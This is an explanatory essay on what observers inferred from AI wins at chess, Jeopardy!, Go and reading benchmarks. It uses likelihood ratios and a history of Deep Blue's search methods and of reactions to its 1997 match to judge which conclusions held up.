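# What Observers Concluded from AI Victories in Games and Benchmarks, and Which Conclusions Held Up

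## What a machine's victory can be taken to show

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have pitted machines against people in games since the field began. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that games are better to study first than complex reality because their rules limit their scope. Four results, three from games and one from a reading test, are usually cited as landmarks.

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 over six games, as IBM's *Deep Blue* recounts. In February 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson won a televised contest of the American quiz show Jeopardy! with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, won four of five games of Go against Lee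 Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, according to Google's post after the match. In January 2018, programs from Microsoft and Alibaba scored 82.650 and 82.44 on a Stanford University reading test, above the human score of 82.304, according to Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). That test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems. Programs later overtook the human score on many other language benchmarks.

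After each victory, observers drew conclusions that went beyond chess, trivia, Go or reading. Some were about what else the machine could do, some about what its makers could build next, and some about how soon machines might match people at everything. These kinds of conclusion need different evidence, but people often fail to distinguish them.

### Narrow systems and general capability

A narrow system is one that engineers built or trained to do one kind of task, such as playing chess. General capability is the ability to do many different tasks well, including tasks for which nobody prepared the system. Without the condition about preparation, a large enough bundle of narrow programs, such as a phone with ten thousand apps, would count as general. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises this objection to definitions that only count tasks, arguing that very large collections of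 narrow capabilities can come close to meeting them while lacking what the definitions were meant to capture.

Researchers have never quite agreed on the goal of AI. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compares two definitions. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of the field, defined AI in 1968 as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, who coined the field's name, had in mind machines that could do tasks that were new to them and for which nobody had prepared them. A computer that beats the chess champion has met Minsky's goal, but its victory is little evidence that it has met McCarthy's.

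The line between narrow and general systems is not sharp. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to an earlier scheme with only those two classes and proposed five levels of generality, the highest of which covers every cognitive task that people do. Game-playing systems sit very near the narrow end. AlphaGo mastered Go on a board of 19 by 19 lines, which is a narrower task than the phrase "plays Go" suggests. A skilled human player can adapt to a smaller or triangular board without relearning the game. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) doubts that AlphaGo could do the same, since its human makers would have to reprogram and retrain it for many such variants. *AlphaViT* (2024) similarly notes that AlphaZero, a more flexible successor to AlphaGo, needs substantial reprogramming before it can play on a board of another size.

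### Five conclusions from one win

An observer who sees a machine win might conclude that it is generally intelligent. Anyone who watched Deep Blue beat Kasparov and inferred that it could also follow a novel or negotiate a contract was making this general-intelligence claim. The more modest transfer claim is that people can put the winning system to other work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Watson wins ‘Jeopardy!’ finale; Ken Jennings welcomes ‘our new computer overlords’* (2011), IBM hoped to sell Watson's question-answering technology for use in hospitals and call-centre help desks.

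The method claim is that the technique behind the win will succeed on other problems, in new systems built with it. Google made a clear version of this claim in its post after the Seoul match, where it described AlphaGo's learning methods as "general purpose" and said it hoped to apply some of them to other challenges.

The pace claim is that a machine's victory shows general AI to be nearer than people had thought. An observer who had expected it in 2060, for example, might move the date to 2040 after seeing Lee Sedol lose. The deflationary claim is that the victory shows little because the task never required intelligence. PBS (2011) recalled that sceptics had played down Deep Blue's win because they saw chess as essentially a matter of complex mathematical problems.

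The method claim can hold when the transfer claim fails, as happened with AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program started from random play, given only the rules, and within 24 hours reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The team used the same algorithm and network architecture for all three games, so the method claim held, at least across these board games. But the team trained a separate copy for each game, and the transfer claim was false of the copy that had learned Go, which was of no use for chess.

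People immediately disputed how far the claim about DeepMind's method extended beyond board games. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) objects that DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero, the version between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, invited readers to infer that the system's mechanisms were general-purpose. At that time, DeepMind had reported no results for AlphaGo outside games in which each player can see everything that is happening.

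Conversely, the transfer claim could be true and the method claim false. A help desk might adopt a quiz program almost unchanged, while every attempt to base a new system on the program's design failed. The pace claim would be false if a method kept succeeding at board games for decades without bringing general AI any closer. Speakers sometimes keep these claims separate. Google called its methods general purpose but acknowledged in the same post that a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was "still a long way" off.

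These claims are not quite independent. A generally intelligent system could take on other work and would mean general AI had already arrived, so the general-intelligence claim implies both the transfer claim and the pace claim. Neither of those implies general intelligence, because a program can be reusable, or can be a sign of faster progress, without being generally intelligent.

### How far a win should move belief

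A win seldom proves any of the five claims. It makes them more or less credible, and probability theory supplies a rule for how much:

new odds = old odds × P(win if the claim is true) ÷ P(win if the claim is false)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. "P(win if the claim is true)" is the probability of the win assuming the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls this probability divided by the probability of the win assuming the claim is false the likelihood ratio, and notes that relevant evidence must be able to distinguish between the truth and falsity of a hypothesis. If the win was equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, however astonishing the win. An enthusiast and a sceptic may start from very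 different odds and still agree on the ratio.

If a stranger in a park turns out to play chess at grandmaster level, how plausible is it that this person could also learn to keep a company's accounts, given the lessons an apprentice gets? How plausible is the same claim about a program that engineers built only for chess?

| | Stranger | Program built for chess |
|---|---|---|
| Old odds that it could learn the accounts | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
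| P(grandmaster play if the claim is true) | 20 in a million | 0.9 |
| P(grandmaster play if the claim is false) | 1 in a million | 0.8 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 1.125 |
| New odds | 20 to 1 (95%) | 1.125 to 1 (53%) |

Both probabilities for the stranger are tiny because hardly anyone plays chess this well, but only their ratio matters. Grandmaster play is twenty times as common among people who could learn the accounts as among people who could not, so belief that the stranger could learn them rises from 50% to 95%. The program plays equally well, but belief in its other abilities rises only from 50% to 53%. Even 50% was a generous starting point for the program. If the odds had started at 1 to 1,000, the same performance would have raised them to about 1 to 890.

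Chollet explains why skill at a game is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using general abilities that also help in learning other skills. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others. Engineers can give a program the skill in other ways, by building in knowledge of the game or adding more practice data. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that treats each new situation like the most similar one in its memory. Given unlimited data, such a table could master any video game with almost no ability to deal with anything new. When engineers can produce a win by such means, the probability that a program without general ability would win is close to 1, which limits how strongly a win can support the claim that the program has general ability. If that probability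 is 0.8, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1.25, because the probability of winning with general ability is at most 1.

The figure of 20 for the stranger is open to dispute. *Learning to Play* points out that people have specialised talents too, and a reader who regards chess as a fairly isolated gift will want a lower number. But the contrast remains even with a ratio of 5, which still raises belief in the stranger to 83%.

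Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that inferring general intelligence from a passed test affirms the consequent, because a method that works only for that test would have passed it too. Roitblat concludes that benchmarks are of no value for inferring the cause of a success. The argument is correct that a pass doesn't prove general intelligence, but it seems too strong to say that a pass is no evidence of it, since the inference about the stranger has the same form and is reasonable. The strength of the evidence depends on how easily something without general ability could have passed, which test designers can partly control. Chollet recommends tasks that are new both to the system and to its developers. Nobody can build a special-purpose device for a task they do not know about, so a good result on such a test is less probable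 if the system lacks general intelligence, and is therefore stronger evidence that the system has it.

The same result can also be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Silver and colleagues considered chess and shogi arguably less suited than Go to AlphaGo's kind of neural network. Success at those games was therefore much more likely if the method worked for board games generally than if it worked only for Go. AlphaZero's results greatly raised the odds that the method was general in this sense, but they barely changed the odds that any one trained copy could do other work.

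Deep Blue's win also bears on the deflationary claim, which holds that the task never required intelligence and so the win shows little. The first half held up, at least if "intelligence" means general intelligence, because Deep Blue had none and still won. The second half does not follow, because the win overturned a major belief. According to Chollet, many people in the 1970s thought that chess required the entire scope of rational thought.

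### Judging an old conclusion

Judging whether a past conclusion was right requires a definite statement, a date, and a later outcome that bears on the statement. The definite statement is the hardest of these to find. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions, and that the verdict largely depends on how one fills in those details. The paper uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check, against several families of definitions, the claim that current systems already are artificial general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a performance-based definition. A claim of general intelligence therefore cannot be checked until it comes with a definition.

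The date of a remark limits what the speaker could have known. In November 2019 Chollet wrote that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had, as far as he knew, "not yet found any application outside of board games". This claim is easier to check than most such remarks because it names two systems and a single counterexample would refute it. But to show that Chollet was mistaken, the counterexample would have to date from before November 2019, since a first application in a later year would show only that the remark had gone out of date.

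An outcome can test a statement only if both concern the same thing. Fortune quoted Luo Si, a chief scientist at Alibaba, as saying in 2018 that the technology behind the company's reading program could gradually be used in customer service, museum tutorials and answers to patients' medical questions. A 2026 chatbot that answers patients' questions bears on this remark only if its makers built it on that technology. Otherwise it shows that machines came to do the job, which is not quite what Luo predicted. Luo also gave no deadline, and "gradually" is consistent with almost any delay.

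Loose wording can even lead to opposite verdicts on the same conclusion. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) says researchers used to expect the techniques for a game as complex as chess to be useful on real-world problems, and responds, "well, no." But IBM says Deep Blue's architecture was widely used in financial modelling. Both may be right if the paper is referring to ways of choosing chess moves and IBM to ways of running many processors at once. Nobody can judge the method claim for chess without knowing which technique it refers to.

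A vague statement is worth quoting as a record of what people felt, but it cannot be judged right or wrong. IBM quotes Kasparov as saying after the 1997 match that he had seen "something similar to an artificial intellect". He was describing an impression, which no later event could confirm or refute. If a speaker's surrounding words make the meaning definite, the statement can be judged on that meaning. The speaker deserves neither credit nor blame for a meaning that a later writer chose because it fit the outcome. The same rule applies to sceptics. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck on the "chorus of critics" who met each new success of AI by saying "that's not thinking". Such a critic can be judged only if they named something that the machine would therefore fail to do.

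## Why chess was thought to require general intelligence

Deep Blue's victory is a fair test of the general-intelligence claim, because people had said long before 1997 what a champion chess machine would have to be like. Their reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. People need general intelligence to play chess well.
2. A machine can play chess well only by thinking as people do.
3. So a machine that beats the world champion will be generally intelligent.

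Few people stated the argument this directly. The premise about people was well supported, but the premise about machines was easy to overlook because almost nothing except people had played chess until the 1950s. The closest thing to a real chess machine was a device that the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, which could win with a king and rook against a lone king.

### Early statements of the argument

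Chess had long been a symbol of intellect. Goethe called it "the touchstone of the intellect" (quoted in Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990, *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*). Computer companies of the 1950s and 1960s shared this view and looked for programmers who played chess (Ensmenger, 2011, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*). According to the Computer History Museum's *Opening Moves*, the early hope was that if a computer could play chess, other problems that seemed to need human intelligence might be solvable.

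The mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on how to program a computer to play chess, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He wrote that people generally thought skilful chess required thinking, so a program that played skilfully would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their concept of thinking. Ensmenger takes this to mean that Shannon saw chess mastery as a sign of general intelligence, but the article seems more cautious. Shannon left open which conclusion people should draw, and narrowing the concept amounts to the deflationary claim. He also credited the machine with speed and freedom from careless errors, and the human mind with flexibility, imagination and the capacity to learn. He was more definite about the method claim. He hoped that chess would act as a "wedge" for more important problems, and listed eight kinds of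 machine that might follow, including ones that would translate languages, route telephone calls and make logical deductions.

Shannon also noted that people could reason badly from a machine's results to how it worked. In the nineteenth century, a supposed chess automaton toured with a human player hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe guessed this correctly, but he argued that a true machine would always win, and the automaton sometimes lost. Shannon called this a non sequitur, since a machine that wins occasionally is easier to build than one that always wins.

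Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, went further than Shannon. They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger attributes this sentence to a 1973 paper by Simon and William Chase, but it had already appeared in the trio's *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958). By Ensmenger's account, the 1958 paper also required the program to make good moves for the right reasons, as a deliberate attempt to simulate human thought. A program that did so might well reveal something about thinking. Their statement did not cover programs that won by other means, so such a win would not refute it.

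In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. In an answer he labelled a speculation, he said that there might be, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence" (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). One of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. A program that could beat everyone at chess and do nothing else would refute this prediction.

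Davis remembered finding the idea far-fetched even in 1979, while acknowledging that hindsight might have coloured the memory. But the programs of the time gave little reason to expect a champion soon. According to Hsu and colleagues, the leading program did not pass a rating of 2000 until that year. An average tournament player was rated about 1500, and a player in the lower half of the grandmaster range about 2550.

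### How a program chooses a move

Shannon's article already outlined a method that needs no general intelligence. In principle, a machine could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. But a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, and Shannon estimated about 10<sup>120</sup> possible lines from the opening position. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

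A practical program therefore looks only a few moves ahead and scores each position it reaches. Shannon's example formula counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The score is White's total minus Black's, so high numbers favour White.

The program then works backwards through the possible moves, on the assumption that each side will choose what is best for itself. This procedure is called minimax. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three possible replies to each:

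| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Value of White's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +8 | +2 | −7 |
| C | +4 | −6 | +9 | −6 |

Black wants a low score, so Black's best replies to A, B and C lead to +1, −7 and −6 respectively. White wants a high score and therefore plays A. Move C could have led to +9, but only if Black had blundered. A program that looks further ahead repeats this process, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

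Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer while scoring fewer positions. Once the program has calculated that A guarantees White +1, it starts on B and finds that the first reply leads to −7. Black can hold B to −7 or lower, so B is worse than A, and the program can skip the other two replies. It drops C after the second reply for the same reason. It has scored six positions instead of nine and still plays A. The saving depends on the order in which it examines the moves. If it had examined B first, then C, then A, it would have scored all nine positions.

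Pruning greatly reduces the number of positions in a deep search. Programmers call one move by one player a ply. According to Hsu and colleagues, each ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38 without pruning and about 6 with it. Over six plies, pruning therefore cuts the total from about 3 billion positions to about 47,000.

Stopping the search at a fixed depth can make a program misjudge a position. A program that looks exactly eight plies ahead may score a line as winning a knight for a pawn, even though the opponent's next move will win the knight back. Programs deal with this by following sequences of captures until the position is stable, as Shannon had recommended.

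None of these steps requires what people would ordinarily call understanding. Chess knowledge enters mainly through the scoring formula, and the rest is counting and comparing. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted machines to play as people do, but they helped develop alpha-beta pruning, a technique that let machines win without playing that way. According to Ensmenger, they adopted it in their 1958 program, and several other people seem to have invented it at about the same time.

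### Deep Blue

By 1990 chess programmers had a fairly good idea of how much computing power a stronger program would need. Hsu and colleagues, who had built Deep Blue's predecessor Deep Thought, reported that each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points and took about six times the computing power. They also described two camps of programmers, one that wanted programs to play as people do and another that wanted whatever worked. The second camp had become dominant in the 1970s because programmers discovered that searching deeper made programs stronger.

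Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second. Its builders expected its successor to examine about a billion, and thought the added speed alone might make it stronger than any human player in history. But they also wrote that Deep Thought "sees far but notices little, remembers everything but learns nothing".

The successor, Deep Blue, examined about 200 million positions a second. Ensmenger counts 30 processors, each with 16 chips made specially for chess, while IBM counts 32 processors. The chips generated legal moves and scored positions. Shannon had imagined a "chess organ" of this kind in 1950 but thought it too expensive to build.

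At 200 million positions a second, a three-minute search covers 36 billion positions. With the number of positions growing sixfold per ply, that is enough to search about 13 plies, which fits Ensmenger's figure of six to eight moves by each side. Without pruning, the same computing power would not quite have reached seven plies. Human masters consider far fewer positions. Shannon described an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked masters to think aloud while choosing a move. One of them considered 44 positions.

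Human knowledge of chess went into the scoring formula. Deep Thought's formula had about 120 adjustable parameters, for things such as the placing of pieces, the support that pawns gave each other and the files open to rooks. The team set many of the weights automatically, by looking for values that made the machine prefer the moves played in 900 games between masters. Chess programs also take their first moves from a stored book of standard openings. Shannon had also suggested this, and remarked that it was hardly cheating because masters do the same.

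This approach is usually called "brute force", which is slightly too simple. Deep Thought's builders had added a rule that made the machine search further wherever a player had only one good reply, and they wrote that this had ended the reign of pure brute force. But the rule only determined where the machine searched more deeply, and it gave the machine no abilities outside chess.

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. According to IBM, the team then improved the scoring formula and the endgame databases and hired more grandmasters as advisers. In the New York rematch of May 1997, Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second, and the next three were draws. Deep Blue won the match by winning the sixth game.

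Hofstadter's prediction was wrong, because chess programs became able to beat anyone without being able to talk about poetry. Davis, writing after the 1996 match, pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer a question as simple as whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Deep Blue's one-point win over Kasparov in the rematch did not by itself prove that it could beat anyone, but Kasparov later wrote in *Science* that the period in which people could compete with machines had ended soon afterwards, and that a chess app on a phone could now be stronger than Deep Blue.

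Davis nevertheless thought that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. He argued that Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and exploiting it. Kasparov's loss in the rematch greatly weakened this example. Davis had anticipated that, and held that a reasoner able to abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one that could not. This may well be true, but chess no longer provided good evidence for it.

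### Why chess skill did not imply general ability

Deep Blue refuted the premise that a machine would have to think as people do to play chess well. The premise that human masters rely on broad abilities held up, and later research made their play look more complex than the early programmers had supposed. Ensmenger cites studies which found that people seldom look more than a move or two ahead and depend heavily on perception and the recognition of familiar patterns.

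Chollet quotes a writer named Reed, whose remark shows how natural it was to mistake chess skill for evidence of general intelligence: "If I beat the world's chess champion, I'd be regarded as highly bright." That inference is reasonable for a person but unreliable for a program. General ability leads to chess skill with enough practice, but a program can have that skill without general ability.

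The general intelligence in the Deep Blue project belonged to the engineers, who worked out how to turn chess into a search problem, designed the chips and decided what the scoring formula should count. In Chollet's terms, people who thought chess required general intelligence had confused the process of intelligence with a product of it. The two are hard to tell apart in a human player, who both does the learning and acquires the skill.

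Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. Like Roitblat in his argument against benchmarks, he seems right that such skill doesn't prove intelligence but too strict in not counting it as evidence.

### What chess did for the rest of AI

Shannon's hope for a wedge did not depend on the machine being intelligent, since chess might still have taught researchers methods that worked elsewhere. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod expressed this hope when he had to justify using his institute's expensive computer for chess. He called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to learn about heredity in general. Ensmenger dates the remark to 1965, while McCarthy, the AI pioneer who made it widely known, thought it was probably 1966.

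Ensmenger argues that the comparison turned out badly, more because of competition than because of chess itself. Tournaments and numerical ratings let chess programmers show steady progress while other branches of AI were producing few results and funders were losing patience. From 1980 there was a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Minimax suited this contest well because it was simple, tolerated programming errors and improved with every new generation of hardware. After a minimax program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned Shannon's preferred alternative, in which the program considers only a few promising moves. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced many strong programs but few theoretical insights.

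McCarthy had made much the same complaint in *AI as Sport* (1997), a month after Kasparov's defeat. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He named human methods that programmers had dropped or never mastered. People ignore most moves without examining them. They also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and think about each part separately before considering how they interact. He thought that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as on the normal board, but existing programs would have too many moves to consider to search deeply.

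The wide board is a good illustration because it separates fast search from a sensible division of the problem. On the ordinary board of 64 squares, both produce strong moves, and observers cannot tell from a tournament result which one a program used. McCarthy proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing, so that programs could win only through better ideas.

Chess still had some value as a research subject. In his own review, McCarthy mentions instructive work done outside the tournaments. Barbara Liskov, for example, showed that textbook advice on winning certain endgames is less a set of instructions than a way to tell whether one position is an improvement on another. McCarthy thought AI in general would need such comparisons. It is also hard to know what researchers would have discovered if they had spent the same years on another game, though Ensmenger suggests that an early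 choice of Go might have led the field in a very different direction.

IBM's account is more favourable. It says Deep Blue's technology helped with drug development, financial modelling and finding patterns in large databases. But IBM names no particular drug or database, and these uses too seem to have drawn on the parallel hardware. Shannon's hope that work on chess would help solve other problems has less support. Machines now translate languages, the fifth item on his list, but they use neural networks trained on text, not minimax. On this evidence, the claim that chess methods would be useful elsewhere mostly failed, although the hardware may have been more useful than the search technique.

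### Language models at the chessboard

If general ability leads to chess skill, a system with broad abilities should play reasonably well. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, offer a way to test this. They can write essays and computer code and answer science questions, and nobody builds them mainly for chess.

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, tested more than 50 of them. In the main experiment each model played 30 games against an opponent that chose its legal moves at random. At every turn the model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost the game if it repeatedly failed to give a valid instruction, and the game was a draw after 100 moves by each side. The researchers compared 15 reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, with 29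 others:

| Result against the random player | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost through invalid instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |

A random player is a weak opponent. Shannon tried one in the 1940s and usually checkmated it in four or five moves. Only one model, OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting, won all 30 games against a random player, and it needed about 20 moves on average. GPT-4o, which had no special training in reasoning, drew 90% of its games and won one.

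Kolasani and colleagues then matched some of the best models against a chess engine of adjustable strength. On its low setting, o3 reached a rating of about 758 on a scale based on Chess.com, slightly above the average player there and far below a master. A model that could do many other things thus played chess like a casual amateur in 2025, 28 years after a machine that could only play chess beat the world champion.

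This does not show that general ability is useless for chess. A clever adult who learned the rules last week would also lose to a club player, because playing well takes years of practice as well as intelligence. But the models had presumably been trained on far more writing about chess than any beginner has read, so inexperience is a weaker explanation for their losses. Kolasani and colleagues conclude that the models' strong reasoning in other fields did not carry over fully to chess.

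Part of the weakness came from the test setup. Nearly all the losses by non-reasoning models came from invalid instructions, so their scores are a poor measure of how well they judged positions. Each move was also a new conversation with no record of the earlier ones, and results varied widely with the format of the prompt. The same model might have received a noticeably different rating under a different setup.

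The experiment also provides some evidence of a link between reasoning and chess. Reasoning models did far better than the others, and letting a model reason for longer raised its score against the random player, by as much as 20% between the low and high settings. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the stronger models of 2026 can play.

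## What observers concluded from Deep Blue

Observers began drawing conclusions from Deep Blue in February 1996, when it won the first game of a match it went on to lose. The rematch in May 1997 prompted many more. A week after it ended, Saletan (1997) ranked twenty reactions for the online magazine Slate, from the crudest ("Computers are conquering us") to the most sophisticated. Some concerned Kasparov's nerves or IBM's marketing, but others made one of the five claims. Several writers were specific enough that we can check what they said.

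### A new kind of mind

After beating Deep Blue's predecessor in 1989, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and "know everything about history and literature and people". He added that this was impossible, implying that no computer would ever beat the champion. Hoekenga (2007) quotes the remark in *Mind over Machine* and notes that neither Deep Blue nor any computer of 2007 could do the other things on his list. Deep Blue had beaten the champion without these abilities, so Kasparov was wrong to think that a computer that could do one could do the others.

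In 1996 Kasparov briefly thought he had met a machine of the kind he had called impossible. During the first game in Philadelphia, Deep Blue gave up a pawn for no immediate return. Kasparov wrote in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he might have offered the same sacrifice himself, and that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table". He was reassured when he later learned that the machine had calculated every line up to the point, six moves on, where it won the pawn back. He spent the rest of the match exploiting its weaknesses. In one game he slightly changed the move order of a well-known opening. A human would have judged the change meaningless, but Deep Blue could not connect the new position with similar ones in its database and failed to find a good plan.

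Kasparov made a similar inference in the second game of the rematch, with worse consequences for him. Deep Blue passed up an obvious gain and made a quiet bishop move instead, which he found so human that he suggested a person had intervened. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) attribute the move to search. The machine spent about 15 minutes on it instead of the usual three because its first choice had turned out worse than it looked.

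Kasparov then resigned that game in a position he could have drawn. His adviser Frederic Friedel explained on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that Kasparov had assumed a computer playing so well must have calculated everything. In fact the drawing line lay slightly beyond the depth of the computer's search, so Kasparov had inferred too much from its strong play, even about chess. If he had drawn and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

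The columnist Charles Krauthammer was the most alarmed. In Time he called Kasparov's single loss in the 1996 match "species-defining". After the rematch, he argued in the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997) that Deep Blue had passed the Turing test for chess. The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if a questioner exchanging typed messages with it could not tell it from a person. Grandmasters said they would have taken Deep Blue's second game for a human one. Krauthammer conceded that the restriction to chess was "a very big caveat", but he was struck that nobody had tried to make the machine play like a person. He thought that if calculation alone could produce something that looked like intuition, more calculation might produce a more general intelligence, as bigger and more complex brains had done in evolution.

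The caveat matters more than Krauthammer allowed, because Turing's questioner may ask about anything, which is what makes the test hard for a narrow system. An opponent who can only exchange chess moves learns only how the machine plays chess. Krauthammer's argument in *Be Afraid* works better as a claim about raw computing power as a method, and he seems to have meant it that way. He did not think Deep Blue was generally intelligent, since he expected general intelligence to need perhaps decades of further advances, and self-awareness perhaps centuries.

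### Was the search too blind to count?

Hofstadter, whose 1979 prediction about chess programs was failing, made the best-known version of the deflationary claim. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told a New York Times reporter in February 1996, in an article that The Spokesman-Review also ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He meant that deep thought was one way to play chess well and that the machine had bypassed it, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". He did not mean that Kasparov was a shallow thinker.

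Two Berkeley philosophers were more dismissive. John Searle told the same reporter that chess was mathematically trivial, because both players can see everything and each position has a best move. A machine that played it better than people mattered no more to him than a pocket calculator. Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, said on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that the 1997 win had "no significance at all" for whether computers would become intelligent as people are. He argued that a fast enough machine can work through the possibilities in chess because the game has complete rules and no connection with the rest of life. Dreyfus thought people cope with everyday life, which has no such boundaries, through an understanding that comes from having bodies and emotions, and that nobody could fully write down as facts.

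Other commentators argued that Deep Blue could not be intelligent because it searched millions of positions "blindly". The Yale computer scientist McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, replied to them three days after the match. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. A real explanation of intelligence has to explain it by parts that are not themselves intelligent. Otherwise it explains nothing.
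2. The workings of any intelligent machine, or of a brain, will therefore look blind from close up.
3. So the blindness of Deep Blue's individual steps does not show that the whole lacks intelligence.

McDermott asked readers to suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons, the right position "just occurs" to him, and everyone calls this insight. If a computer did the same thing, people would see it laboriously checking all 10,000 positions and would call it mechanical. McDermott doubted that grandmasters search as Deep Blue does, but he objected that people were relying on introspection, which reveals very little of what a brain is doing.

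This seems a good reply to the objection about blindness, but it gives no reason to call Deep Blue intelligent. McDermott thought a much stronger objection was that Deep Blue lacked breadth, which he took to be the essence of intelligence. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. He concluded that it was a "little bit" intelligent.

McDermott also compared thinking with flight, but reached the opposite verdict from Hofstadter. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it does not flap its wings. McDermott likened thinking to flying, which can be done with or without flapping, while Hofstadter likened it to flapping, which is only one way to fly. They do not seem to have disagreed about what the machine could do, and their dispute was largely about what the word "thinking" should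 mean.

Van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, also looked for a position between "alarmists" and "deflationists". He argued that Deep Blue's search was not mindless, because it relied on rules of thumb that the team had drawn from expert play. He credited Deep Blue with "formal intelligence", which suits closed and well-defined problems, but said it had no common sense.

### The AI effect

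The AI effect is people's tendency to stop regarding something as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. In *Happy Deep Blue Day*, Davies (2006) calls Deep Blue a great example of this effect and repeats the researchers' joke that AI stands for "Almost Implemented".

Deep Blue's own makers said it was not AI. Three weeks after the 1996 match, the team's manager, C. J. Tan, told Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, "This chess project is not AI." In Tan's view, people call a problem AI until they understand it, and then they reduce it to computation. IBM also said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence.

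In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, Korf (1997) called IBM's claim that Deep Blue did not use AI absurd, since the program's main method was among the oldest techniques in the field. He suspected that IBM was avoiding a term tainted by broken promises. He also argued that when each successful branch of AI takes a new name, AI is left with only its failures and untested ideas. The reputation of AI has since improved, and IBM now describes the victory as heralding a future in which supercomputers and artificial intelligence could simulate human thinking.

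The AI effect is sometimes reasonable. Before Deep Blue, a person could reasonably believe that world-class chess required general intelligence. Deep Blue played world-class chess and could do nothing else, which is the kind of evidence that should change that belief. Shannon had foreseen that people would have to either admit that machines think or narrow their concept of thinking, and someone who narrows it because of this evidence has learned something from the result.

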